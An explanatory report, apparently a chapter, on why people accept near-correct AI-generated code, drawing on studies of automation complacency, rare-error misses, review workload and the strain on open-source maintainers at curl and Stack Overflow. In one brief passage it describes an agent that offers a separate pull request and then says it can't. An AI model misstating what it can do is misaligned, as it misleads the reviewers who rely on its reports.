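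Perry and colleagues studied people writing code rather than judging finished answers. They randomly gave 33 of 47 participants access to an AI assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model. All participants could search the web. The table shows the share of participants whose solution had no security mistakes.

| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
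| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Convert a number to text, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

The group with AI did worse on the first four tasks, but on all five it rated its answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. On the C task, some people solved an easier version of the problem, which left less room for security mistakes.

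The group without AI had only 14 people, so each accounts for about 7 percentage points in the table. When the researchers combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the effect of AI on security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) also cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with AI introduced only about 10% more security bugs than those without it.

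Participants may have been confident in the code because it looked professional, because it came from an AI, or because it ran. One participant added a missing line to the AI's code, wrote tests for whether it worked, and submitted it when they passed. The tests didn't check security, and the code was insecure.

### What happens when people know that AI wrote the code

In surveys, reviewers say they are less willing to accept code when they know AI wrote it, which suggests they aren't inclined to defer to machines. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% had less initial trust in the AI-written ones. If doubts remained after review, 44% would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

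In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when the changes had passed automatic tests. This held for all eight kinds of change surveyed. The survey may overstate the difference, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional explanation from a person.

Lower stated trust seems to have little effect on what reviewers accept. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 385 participants a code review with a suggested revision to accept or reject. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was labeled as written by a person or an AI, and whether the revision was correct.

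The label had no statistically supported effect on people's decisions, but complexity did. People accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. Similarly, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong suggestions on mazes that were harder to check. The effect of complexity isn't direct evidence of plausibility bias, because complex code is not necessarily polished. But Singh and colleagues had expected complexity to make reviewers rely more on quick judgements, and people can judge appearance quickly.

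An earlier experiment did find that labels affected acceptance. According to Rahman and colleagues, Huang and colleagues showed pull requests to 37 students, who accepted slightly fewer of those labeled as machine-generated. The label referred to an automatic repair tool that predated language models.

Labelling code as AI-written can change how long people look at it. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI. Each section had the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference came from the label or the prompt shown with it.

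Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. They spent about 15 seconds, or 60%, longer on one 25-line section. But their eyes moved in steps of about the same length, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they read the code no more thoroughly. Several participants had said they reviewed AI-written code more carefully.

It is unclear whether the extra time helped. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the reviews realistic, but did not measure how many the participants found. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. But in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who spent longer checking factual claims were hardly any more accurate.

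The most favourable result for labelling AI-generated code comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*. They asked 28 people to check and repair code from GitHub Copilot and told only half of them where it came from. An earlier version of the paper, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), reports that those who were told did better at both checking and repairing. They also tended to use search tools more, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

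These results are compatible because the tasks were different. Tang and colleagues' participants had to repair the code, and those who knew its origin paid more attention to the comments, which contained the instructions given to Copilot. They may have done better because they compared the code with what it was supposed to do. Singh and colleagues' participants only had to accept or reject a revision. Their experiment deserves more weight on that decision because it was far larger and measured acceptance directly. A label alone therefore seems unlikely to stop reviewers from accepting many near-correct answers, though it may help people who go on to work with the code.

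### Whether polish misleads experts too

Experts seem to respond to some of the same cues as beginners. In Li and colleagues' experiment, comments increased the use of AI code by about the same amount whatever the programmer's expertise. The researchers suggest that experts may take comments as a sign of quality, while beginners need them to understand the code. But half the participants had three years of programming experience or less, so the study provides little evidence about very experienced developers.

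Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and overlooking wrong answers about it. This is weak evidence, because with 12 participants they could have detected only a very large difference.

Knowledge of the specific kind of error probably helps more than general experience. In Perry and colleagues' study, people who had taken a security class wrote more secure code overall. Those with security experience were also less likely to copy the AI's output on two of the tasks:

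| Task | Output copied by people with security experience | Output copied by people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 9% | 22% |
| Add a record to a database | 7% | 25% |
| Sign a message digitally | 17% | 15% |
| Open files only from one folder | 5% | 5% |

On the C task, nobody copied the AI's output directly.

Experts are probably less likely to accept near-correct answers in their own field because they know what errors to look for, even if polish affects them as much as it affects beginners. A security specialist, for example, may find tidy code reassuring but still knows to look for two dots in a file path.

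### How far the older findings apply to current models

The error rates from Kabir and colleagues and from Perry and colleagues describe models that are several generations old, so they are not reliable estimates of how often current tools are wrong. People have also had years to learn that fluent answers can contain mistakes. The findings about how people react to comments, length and confident wording could still apply, because they concern the reader more than the model.

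Some changes in presentation may matter little. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several styles of AI explanation in prediction tasks and found no evidence that the style substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

Better models also reduce the harm from plausibility bias. In the invented example above, suppose that the model is correct 90% of the time instead of 70%, and that the same shares of correct and wrong answers are tidy. A tidy answer is then about 90% likely to be correct, but a reader who gives tidiness as much weight as before will estimate about 95%. The overestimate falls from about 12 percentage points to about 4. The reader is right to trust this model more because of its record, but a tidy answer from it is still hardly more likely to be correct than any other.

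## Why reviewers stop checking answers that look right

Near-correct answers also get through because nobody looks at them closely. People tend to watch a machine less carefully when it has usually been right, and people on busy teams leave some of the checking to tests, colleagues or another AI. Skipping a check is often a sensible use of time, but the errors it lets through are mostly ones that only a careful check would have found.

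### Automation complacency

**Automation complacency** means monitoring a machine less closely because it has usually been right. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions generally have three parts: someone is monitoring an automated system, they do so less often than they should, and this leads to failures. Under the second part, a developer who checks code less often isn't complacent if the code needs less checking.

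*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In four half-hour sessions, 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, at a high or low level, in some conditions and switched between high and low every ten minutes in others.

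After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing malfunctions the system had missed when its reliability was constant than when it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the system was. So complacency seems to depend on what else needs people's attention as well as on the machine's record.

Developers who review AI-written code between their own tasks also divide their attention. But noticing a malfunction in the simulator mostly required looking in time, whereas a reviewer can read the faulty median function from the first section and still miss the problem. A pull request also waits until someone is ready to read it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether busy reviewers look at the code than about what they notice when they do.

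A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which leads to two kinds of mistake. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, such as accepting a faulty fix from an AI. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, such as overlooking a bug that an automatic reviewer didn't flag.

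The review predates coding assistants, so its conclusions may not fully apply to them. They are still a reason to doubt that a reminder to "always check AI output" will change much.

### Missing errors because they are rare

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search pictures somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that the searchers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who kept finding nothing ended each search sooner.

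Fleck and Mitroff offered another explanation. They asked 20 young adults to each search 1,400 displays for a tool among up to 17 other objects. Half the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed without corrections | Tools missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With corrections, the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many misses were slips, in which people noticed the tool just after pressing the key for "nothing here". Such slips probably explain few missed errors in code review, because reviewing a change takes much longer and a reviewer can withdraw an approval.

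A study of breast cancer screening suggests that rarity also matters in slower, expert work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 scans with known cancers and 50 healthy ones to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the scans in that work showed cancer. Months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a single session, where half showed cancer.

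The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. Of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, all six readers found seven in the later session, so those seven were not especially hard to see. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment. But Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have reduced misses in normal work.

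Radiologists resemble code reviewers more than people in a keyboard experiment do, because they are experts who take their time and whose mistakes have consequences. But a cancer is visible in the scan, while a reviewer may see an error in code only by comparing the code with the requirement. A reviewer can also run the code. Even in medical images, rare targets aren't always missed more often. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Rare errors are plausibly harder to catch in code review, but these studies don't establish that.

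If the effect carries over, the rarest kinds of error may be the hardest to catch. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer may likewise notice common AI mistakes, such as missing error handling, but overlook one that appears once in a thousand changes.

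When a tool makes fewer errors, reviewers may miss a larger share of them, but fewer may still get through in total. Suppose reviewers miss 12% of errors when errors are common and 30% when they are rare. If a tool makes 300 errors in 1,000 pull requests, 36 get through. If a better tool makes 10 errors in the same number of pull requests, 3 get through.

### When less checking makes sense

Developers who check less because a tool has improved may be right to do so, since fewer checks are worth the time when errors are rarer. Evans and colleagues similarly think that the human response to rare targets is usually adaptive, because something very unlikely probably hasn't happened, but that it may serve people badly in tasks such as cancer screening.

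Skipping a check becomes careless when the decision no longer depends on the stakes or on relevant evidence. A developer who accepts code for a chart after looking at the chart is probably using their time well, but they are being complacent if they accept code for calculating salaries just as quickly because the charts were fine.

Some companies skip reviews deliberately. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, releases most of its own low-risk changes without human review, its chief executive, Harjot Gill, says in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026). The company tracks the defects that each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review must have a person review their work until their record improves. The amount of checking therefore depends on the risk of the change and the engineer's record, although that record includes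 only defects that somebody has noticed.

A run of answers that seem correct is also weaker evidence of a tool's reliability than it may appear, because some may be near-correct answers whose errors the developer missed. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the developer notices only half of the wrong answers, the chance that 20 in a row *seem* correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

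Once developers stop checking, they stop learning how often the tool is wrong. If the error rate rises, for example because they have moved on to harder tasks, they may not find out until something breaks. Carefully checking a few randomly chosen answers would keep their estimate of the error rate current and take far less time than checking everything.

### Volume, tests and other reviewers

Reviewers who are as vigilant as ever can also check less because they have more to review. Someone with an hour a day for reviews can spend 15 minutes on each of four pull requests, but only 5 minutes on each of twelve. At the company studied by He and colleagues, for example, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as the number grew.

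Kerner reports that 67% of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders in a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software teams, said pull requests had grown. Gill says nobody can read so much code line by line, "so people skim". CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe people can't keep up, but reviewers describe the same problem in another study. Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners what made AI-written pull requests harder to approve than human-written ones. Of the 158 who described them as harder, 27% mentioned large changes, the amount of code or overload. The answers don't distinguish fatigue from lack of time.

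Passing tests can also replace a careful reading. In the LeadDev survey, 11% said that they mostly check whether AI-written code runs and passes its tests. Rahman and colleagues found that 41.0% of reviewers usually treat tests of the risky behaviour as enough to approve a human-written change, compared with 23.8% for an AI-written one. They note that an AI-written test can repeat a wrong assumption in the code. For example, an agent that wrote the faulty median function might add this test:

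```python
assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3
```

In Python, `assert` stops the program if the condition after it is false. The faulty function returns 3, so the test passes, even though the correct median is 2.5. A reviewer who sees only the passing result learns that the agent's code and test agree.

People may also check less because they expect somebody else to check. An author may count on the reviewer to find mistakes, while the reviewer assumes the author has tested the code. Suppose a person working alone misses 30% of errors. Two people who check independently and just as carefully will both miss only 9%. But if each checks less carefully because of the other and misses 60%, they will both miss 36%, which is worse than the 30% missed by one careful person.

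Experiments on image searches have had mixed results on whether a second person helps. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve searches for rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Neither worked. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite another study in which a second searcher did help. None of this work involved code, where two reviewers may know different parts of the system and look for different problems.

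An AI reviewer's approval creates a similar risk. In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. An agent that misunderstood the request may repeat the misunderstanding when it reviews the code. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst quoted by Kerner, supports using AI in review but wouldn't let the agent that wrote the code have the final say.

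People are still involved in review despite the 47%. In the same survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% gave both answers. And 74% said that a person always or usually verifies the problems an AI reviewer flags. This catches false alarms, but a person who looks only at flagged lines won't find a bug that the AI missed. How much this matters depends partly on how many errors AI reviewers find.

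### Losing the knowledge needed to check

A reviewer who has time to check may still not know enough to do it well. **Comprehension debt** is the gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to maintain and change it safely. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* examines this gap using 621 diary entries that 207 students wrote during an eight-week project at Karlstad University in Sweden.

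Some students accepted AI code without understanding it, and others relied on AI so much that they spent less time reading documentation or working through errors. One student wrote that they struggled to understand even the simplest syntax when they later wanted to change such code. These habits made students more likely to miss errors in AI code, which the study calls "verification bypass".

Students who know little can fall into a vicious circle in which they rely on AI, learn less from the work, and become less able to judge the next answer. This suggests that telling students to verify AI output isn't enough, because they first have to learn how.

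AI doesn't always have this effect, and some students used it to improve their understanding. One wrote that they mostly used it to find problems in their own code and explain things they didn't understand. Another rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it. The diaries don't measure errors or skill, so they can't show how common the vicious circle is. The students were also still learning to program, and an experienced developer might lose skill more slowly or not at all.

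For professionals, unfamiliar code may be a more immediate problem than lost skill. Only 26% of LeadDev's respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, while 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. Just 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the wider system. These answers concern confidence, not tested understanding, and reviewers don't always understand every detail of a colleague's code either.

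### How people check in practice

In summer 2025, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty asked scientists who program to describe one recent task they had used AI for and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable (*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, 2026). The table covers 506 usable accounts, many of which mention more than one kind of check.

| Reported check | Share of accounts |
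|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Relied on intuition or knowledge of the field | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or other expert | 2.0% |

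Most of these checks can catch an obvious failure, but many near-correct answers would pass them. Running the faulty median function on a file of salaries, for example, produces a believable number and no error message. Scientists may find wrong results especially hard to recognise, because they often write code to answer questions whose answers they don't know.

The percentages probably understate how much people checked. O'Brien and colleagues counted only checks people explicitly mentioned, so someone who described looking at a chart did not also count as having run the code. They also treated "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant automated tests. Many of the tasks were small, such as reformatting data or changing a chart, so a quick look may have been enough.

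People's confidence in their evaluation of the output was linked more closely to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task than to the checks they described, where the link was unreliable. A scientist who feels sure an answer is right may therefore have checked it no more thoroughly than one who has doubts.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them, and only AI reviewers for another 22.7%. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

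But someone may have checked a pull request that has no recorded review. A project maintainer can read a change, run it and merge it without leaving a comment, and Duma and colleagues count that as no review. In the projects for which they had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing almost the same share of each.

| In the same projects | Written by AI agents | Written by people |
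|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| A person visibly took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed only by people, as a share of those reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Reviewers' comments that gave instructions to an AI agent, as a share of human comments | 25.9% | 1.6% |

Visible human review was therefore uncommon in these projects regardless of who wrote the code, and the 61.4% figure is poor evidence that people neglect AI-written changes in particular. However, the comparison doesn't account for the size or difficulty of the changes. If the AI-written changes needed more scrutiny, the same level of review could still be too low.

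People did participate differently. When they commented on an agent's pull request, they were much more likely to tell an agent what to do, such as to fix a failed test. Someone may give such an instruction after reading carefully or after only glancing at an error message. The other human comments range from detailed criticism to "looks good to me", and Duma and colleagues did not measure their quality.

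### Why reviewers' accounts may differ from the records

Reviewers say they hold AI-written changes to a higher standard. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one, while 27.6% require about the same. Respondents were also more than twice as likely to block an AI-written change as a human-written one if part of it remained uncertain. 5.5% would approve the AI-written change and note the uncertainty, compared with 19.8% for the human-written one.

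But they didn't report using a wider range of checks. For code with complicated logic, they chose an average of 2.9 kinds of check for AI-written changes and 3.0 for human-written ones. More of them would run or inspect tests for AI-written changes (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for human-written ones) or rewrite part of the logic themselves (20.5%, compared with 11.1%), but fewer would ask for clarification. "More evidence" therefore seems to mean different checks, and perhaps more thorough ones.

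These answers look so different from GitHub's records partly because the two describe different things. Rahman and colleagues asked people with review experience what they do when they review a change. Duma and colleagues counted all pull requests, including any that no reviewer opened. Reviewers could be strict with the changes they examine while many other changes get no attention.

If reviewers work the way they say they do, the records also understate how much they check AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to rank eight review activities by how much time they take. For AI-written changes, running the code locally moved up from an average rank of 6.0 to 4.9, while writing feedback moved down from 5.3 to 6.1. Feedback is recorded on GitHub, but running code locally usually leaves no trace there.

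The survey answers may be too favourable for other reasons. People may remember their more careful reviews, or answer as a responsible reviewer should. Many may mean to block a doubtful change but approve it when a release is due. Asking about human-written and AI-written changes in the same questionnaire could also encourage people to report a difference, though Rahman and colleagues let respondents say they treated both the same.

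Scientists' reported coding habits may differ from what they do on a particular task. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, about 29% of the scientists said they regularly used unit tests (automatic tests of small parts of a program), but only 2.8% mentioned automated tests when describing one real task. The task may not have needed such tests, or people may have left them out of a short answer. Experiments with labels also suggest that reviewers who say they distrust AI-written code don't necessarily reject more of its errors.

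Many reviewers may therefore have raised their standards for AI-written code without applying them consistently. The surveys are better evidence of those standards and the records of visible activity, but neither measures how many near-correct changes reviewers catch.

### A study that would settle it

Researchers could adapt Evans and colleagues' method by placing changes they know are almost right in a company's normal review queue. Reviewers would agree beforehand to take part, without knowing when the changes would appear, and an automatic block would keep any faulty change out of the product. The researchers would use real errors from AI tools, after confirming by hand that each change was wrong but passed the company's tests.

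The researchers would record which files each reviewer opened, whether they ran the code, and whether they approved the change. They would also ask the same reviewers Rahman and colleagues' questions, to compare what each person said with what that person did. They would need to record activity on the reviewers' own computers, because GitHub's records wouldn't include local tests or reading without commenting.

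Months later, the reviewers would examine the same changes again, this time knowing that half were faulty. If they found an error that they had missed in normal work, they probably had the knowledge to catch it but had not checked closely enough. If they missed it both times, better knowledge or tools would probably help more than a reminder to be careful.

The researchers could also vary one condition at a time. For example, they could show only some reviewers an AI reviewer's approval, or tell only some that a second person would review the change. Varying the queue length would test the effect of volume. Comparing low-risk and high-risk changes would help distinguish sensible skipping from carelessness, since a sensible reviewer should check high-risk changes more thoroughly.

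The planted errors would have to be rare. Too many could make reviewers unusually alert to errors of the same kind, and the study would then overestimate how many they normally catch. In the first of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 102 students searching for a letter T among Ls found more of the real targets when the researchers added displays with known targets and feedback. Later experiments suggested that the added targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with similar targets.

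Keeping planted errors rare would make the study large. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between miss rates of 30% and 12%, the researchers would need about 80 planted errors in each condition. With one planted error per 100 pull requests, that comes to about 8,000 pull requests per condition. The large company that He and colleagues studied produced 196,212 in 28 months, so a company of that size could manage this, but a small open-source project could not. Its volunteers could also reasonably object to spending their time on planted errors.

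## How the cost of checking passes to reviewers and maintainers

People often have to check AI output that someone else submitted. A contributor can produce a believable change or bug report in minutes, while a reviewer may need an hour to discover that it is wrong. This problem is especially visible on question-and-answer sites and in **open-source** projects, whose code anyone can read, reuse and propose changes to. Many people who check submissions there are volunteers.

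### Why the submitter's figures miss the cost

In a made-up example, a contributor needs an hour to write a fix by hand, and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check it. With an AI tool, the contributor can submit an unchecked fix every ten minutes, but only one in six is right.

| In one hour of the contributor's time | By hand | With AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes submitted | 1 | 6 |
| Fixes accepted | 1 | 1 |
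| Reviewer's time | 20 minutes | 120 minutes |

A contributor who submits six AI-written fixes to get one accepted seems six times as productive, to anyone who counts pull requests, as one who submits a single fix that is accepted. The reviewer takes six times as long to get the same result. This can happen even if the AI-written fixes are no harder to read than other code, because near-correct fixes look good enough that the reviewer can't reject them at a glance.

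Measures of a submitter's productivity usually leave out the reviewer's time. METR's first trial, for example, counted the time developers spent revising their work after review, but not the time reviewers spent. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 people with experience of code review, one reviewer objected to AI use that saves the submitter ten minutes but takes an hour of the reviewer's time. The submitter could truthfully report a saving, although the two together had lost 50 minutes.

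*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about "AI slop", a common name for low-quality content made with AI, usually in large amounts. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. One developer wrote that coding had become faster but review took longer, so there seemed to be no benefit.

Baltes and colleagues compare this to a **tragedy of the commons**, in which people overuse a shared resource, here reviewers' attention, because each gets the full benefit but bears only part of the harm. The posts explain the complaint well but can't show how common it is, because the researchers searched for the exact phrase "AI slop", which mostly returns posts by people unhappy with AI output, and excluded a thread about using AI successfully.

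### Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Stack Overflow's moderators banned AI-written answers on 5 December. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) explains that the answers were often wrong, typically looked as if they might be good, and were very easy to produce. Many people posted them without the expertise or willingness to check them. Recognising a bad one often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject well, which was much slower than dealing with an obvious failure would have been. Thousands of these answers arrived, and they overwhelmed the volunteers who look after the site's quality.

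The moderators therefore decided to act against users instead of judging every post. They can penalise someone for posting AI-written content even if it would otherwise be acceptable. This saves checking, but the ban also covers rewording, so an expert who writes a correct answer and asks ChatGPT to improve the English breaks the rule.

The moderators first called the ban temporary because only some of them had been present that weekend and they didn't think they had the right to set a permanent policy. In late July 2026 the ban was still in force and no longer temporary, and it covered everything people post on the site except their own profiles.

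The company lets each site in its wider network, Stack Exchange, set its own rule. DevClass's *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes a trial in which AI answers to unanswered questions stay hidden until community members have verified them. Volunteers still do the checking, but they do it before readers see the answers.

Both approaches depend on having enough experts, and Stack Overflow is losing them. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were leaving at an increasing rate. The study links their departure to generative AI, though not specifically to the work of checking AI answers.

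### False security reports at curl

curl is free software that other programs use to transfer data over the internet. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. In 2019 the project started a **bug bounty**, which pays people who report security flaws, with the help of HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes.

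*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-generated submissions reduced the share of valid reports from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. If each report takes an hour to check, the team now spends 20 to 30 hours for each real flaw it finds, up from about six. An article quoted in the paper about the end of the programme describes seven reports arriving within 16 hours.

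The bounty gave people a reason to submit unchecked reports. Someone who could generate a report with almost no effort might gain from a one-in-30 chance of payment, because they lost very little if the report was rejected. The curl project ended the programme on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

The curl team kept accepting reports, including AI-assisted ones. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026). The project took reports on GitHub for a month, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

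The quality of reports then improved sharply. "The slop situation is not a problem anymore," Stenberg wrote in April in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Almost every report now involved AI. In an informal poll, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. Ending the payments may have helped curl, but so many projects noticing the change at once suggests that better AI tools were a large part of the reason.

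Reports have improved, but the work of handling them has not decreased. The table roughly compares the two years, assuming that 5% of reports were valid in 2025 and 15.5% in 2026. The figure for ordinary bugs uses the 43% average that Stenberg gives in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) for reports earlier that year.

| | 2025 | Same length of time in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100 | 200 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 5 | 31 |
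| Ordinary bugs | Unknown | 86 |
| Neither | Up to 95 | 83 |

The team now has far more real problems to fix and may have almost as many unhelpful reports to read. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said that reports were arriving more than once a day and were typically "very detailed and long". He was working more than ever, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours. According to his weekly email of 12 June 2026, 18 vulnerabilities were awaiting announcement, up from 13 a week earlier.

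People disagree about whether a long report of a real problem counts as slop. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, describe AI-assisted reports that are hundreds of lines long, convoluted and repetitive. Stenberg doesn't call them slop, because they identify real problems. Baltes and colleagues argue that the unnecessary length is slop, because it doesn't make the finding easier to assess. Either way, reporters could save maintainers time by shortening these reports.

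Good AI tools still produce some near-correct findings. Of the 45 findings from one scan of curl, Stenberg and his team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs, while three weren't bugs. The fix suggested in the remaining finding would have replaced correct code with a version that introduced the vulnerability the finding described. A maintainer who trusted the scanner after 41 useful findings might have accepted that fix.

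### The price of ignoring AI reports

Maintainers who discarded every AI-assisted report unread would save a lot of time but miss real flaws. At curl, they would now discard almost every report. In October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

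The co-founder of AISLE, which sells AI security tools, argues that the spread of AI has made the typical report worse and the best reports better. AISLE says its system found five of curl's published vulnerabilities. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but Stenberg's hundred good reports support it.

As with AI-written code, checking a report is worthwhile if it is expected to save more time than it takes. Even if only one report in 30 is valid and each takes an hour to check, checking them all is worthwhile if a missed flaw would take up more than 30 hours of people's time in total. A serious flaw in software with billions of installations could easily take up far more.

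A few maintainers do the checking, while everyone who uses the software benefits. Checking can be worthwhile for society and still exhaust the people who do it. Paying maintainers, adding more of them, or having reporters check their own findings first would ease this problem. Some of the load may be temporary. A commenter on *High-Quality Chaos* who works on HAProxy, a program that distributes internet traffic between servers, said its developers were clearing a backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and expected to save time later.

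### What happens to AI-written pull requests

The evidence of extra work is more modest for pull requests. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations, each about a particular block of changed code, from 300 open-source projects. Conversations had 11.8% more rounds of comments when people reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed other people's code.

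Human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations. The comparison also uses only part of the total, because an AI started the review in more than half of the conversations and a person reviewed an agent's code in only 6,519.

Some of the extra rounds came from agents' replies and may not reflect closer checking. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to create a separate pull request and then said it couldn't. Reviewers also asked questions to understand the change in only 17% of their opening comments on agents' code, compared with 31% on human-written code. Comment counts don't measure review time either, since a reviewer may test a change for an hour and write one line about it.

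Afroz and colleagues used 2023 and 2024 data on 294 popular open-source projects to predict how often the projects would have accepted pull requests in 2025 if earlier patterns had continued. The table shows how the actual figures differed from the predictions.

| Contributors | Number of pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| Returning | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| One-time | +5.8% | −18.2% |

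Projects merged roughly 41% of pull requests from one-time contributors, compared with a predicted 50%. But these contributors account for only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests per week across all the projects. Returning contributors submitted nearly all the rest, so the data don't show a large increase in pull requests from strangers.

One-time contributors' work may have become worse, or maintainers may have become stricter with people they didn't know. The researchers can't tell which, because they didn't observe who used AI, and other changes in 2025 may also have contributed. The overall merge rate fell by less than the rate in either group, which shouldn't happen when the mix of contributors barely changes. Each figure comes from a separate model, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

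### What makes an AI pull request worth reviewing

Reviewers often decide whether a pull request is worth their time before they read the code closely. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 66.5% of respondents wanted an AI-written pull request to pass its tests first, 56.9% wanted a clear description or purpose, and 41.8% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. 19.2% applied the same criteria whoever wrote the code. The table shows what made respondents more likely to postpone or skip a review.

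| Feature of the AI-written pull request | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Vague or generic AI-written description | 64.9% |
| Very large change, not clearly divided into parts | 51.0% |
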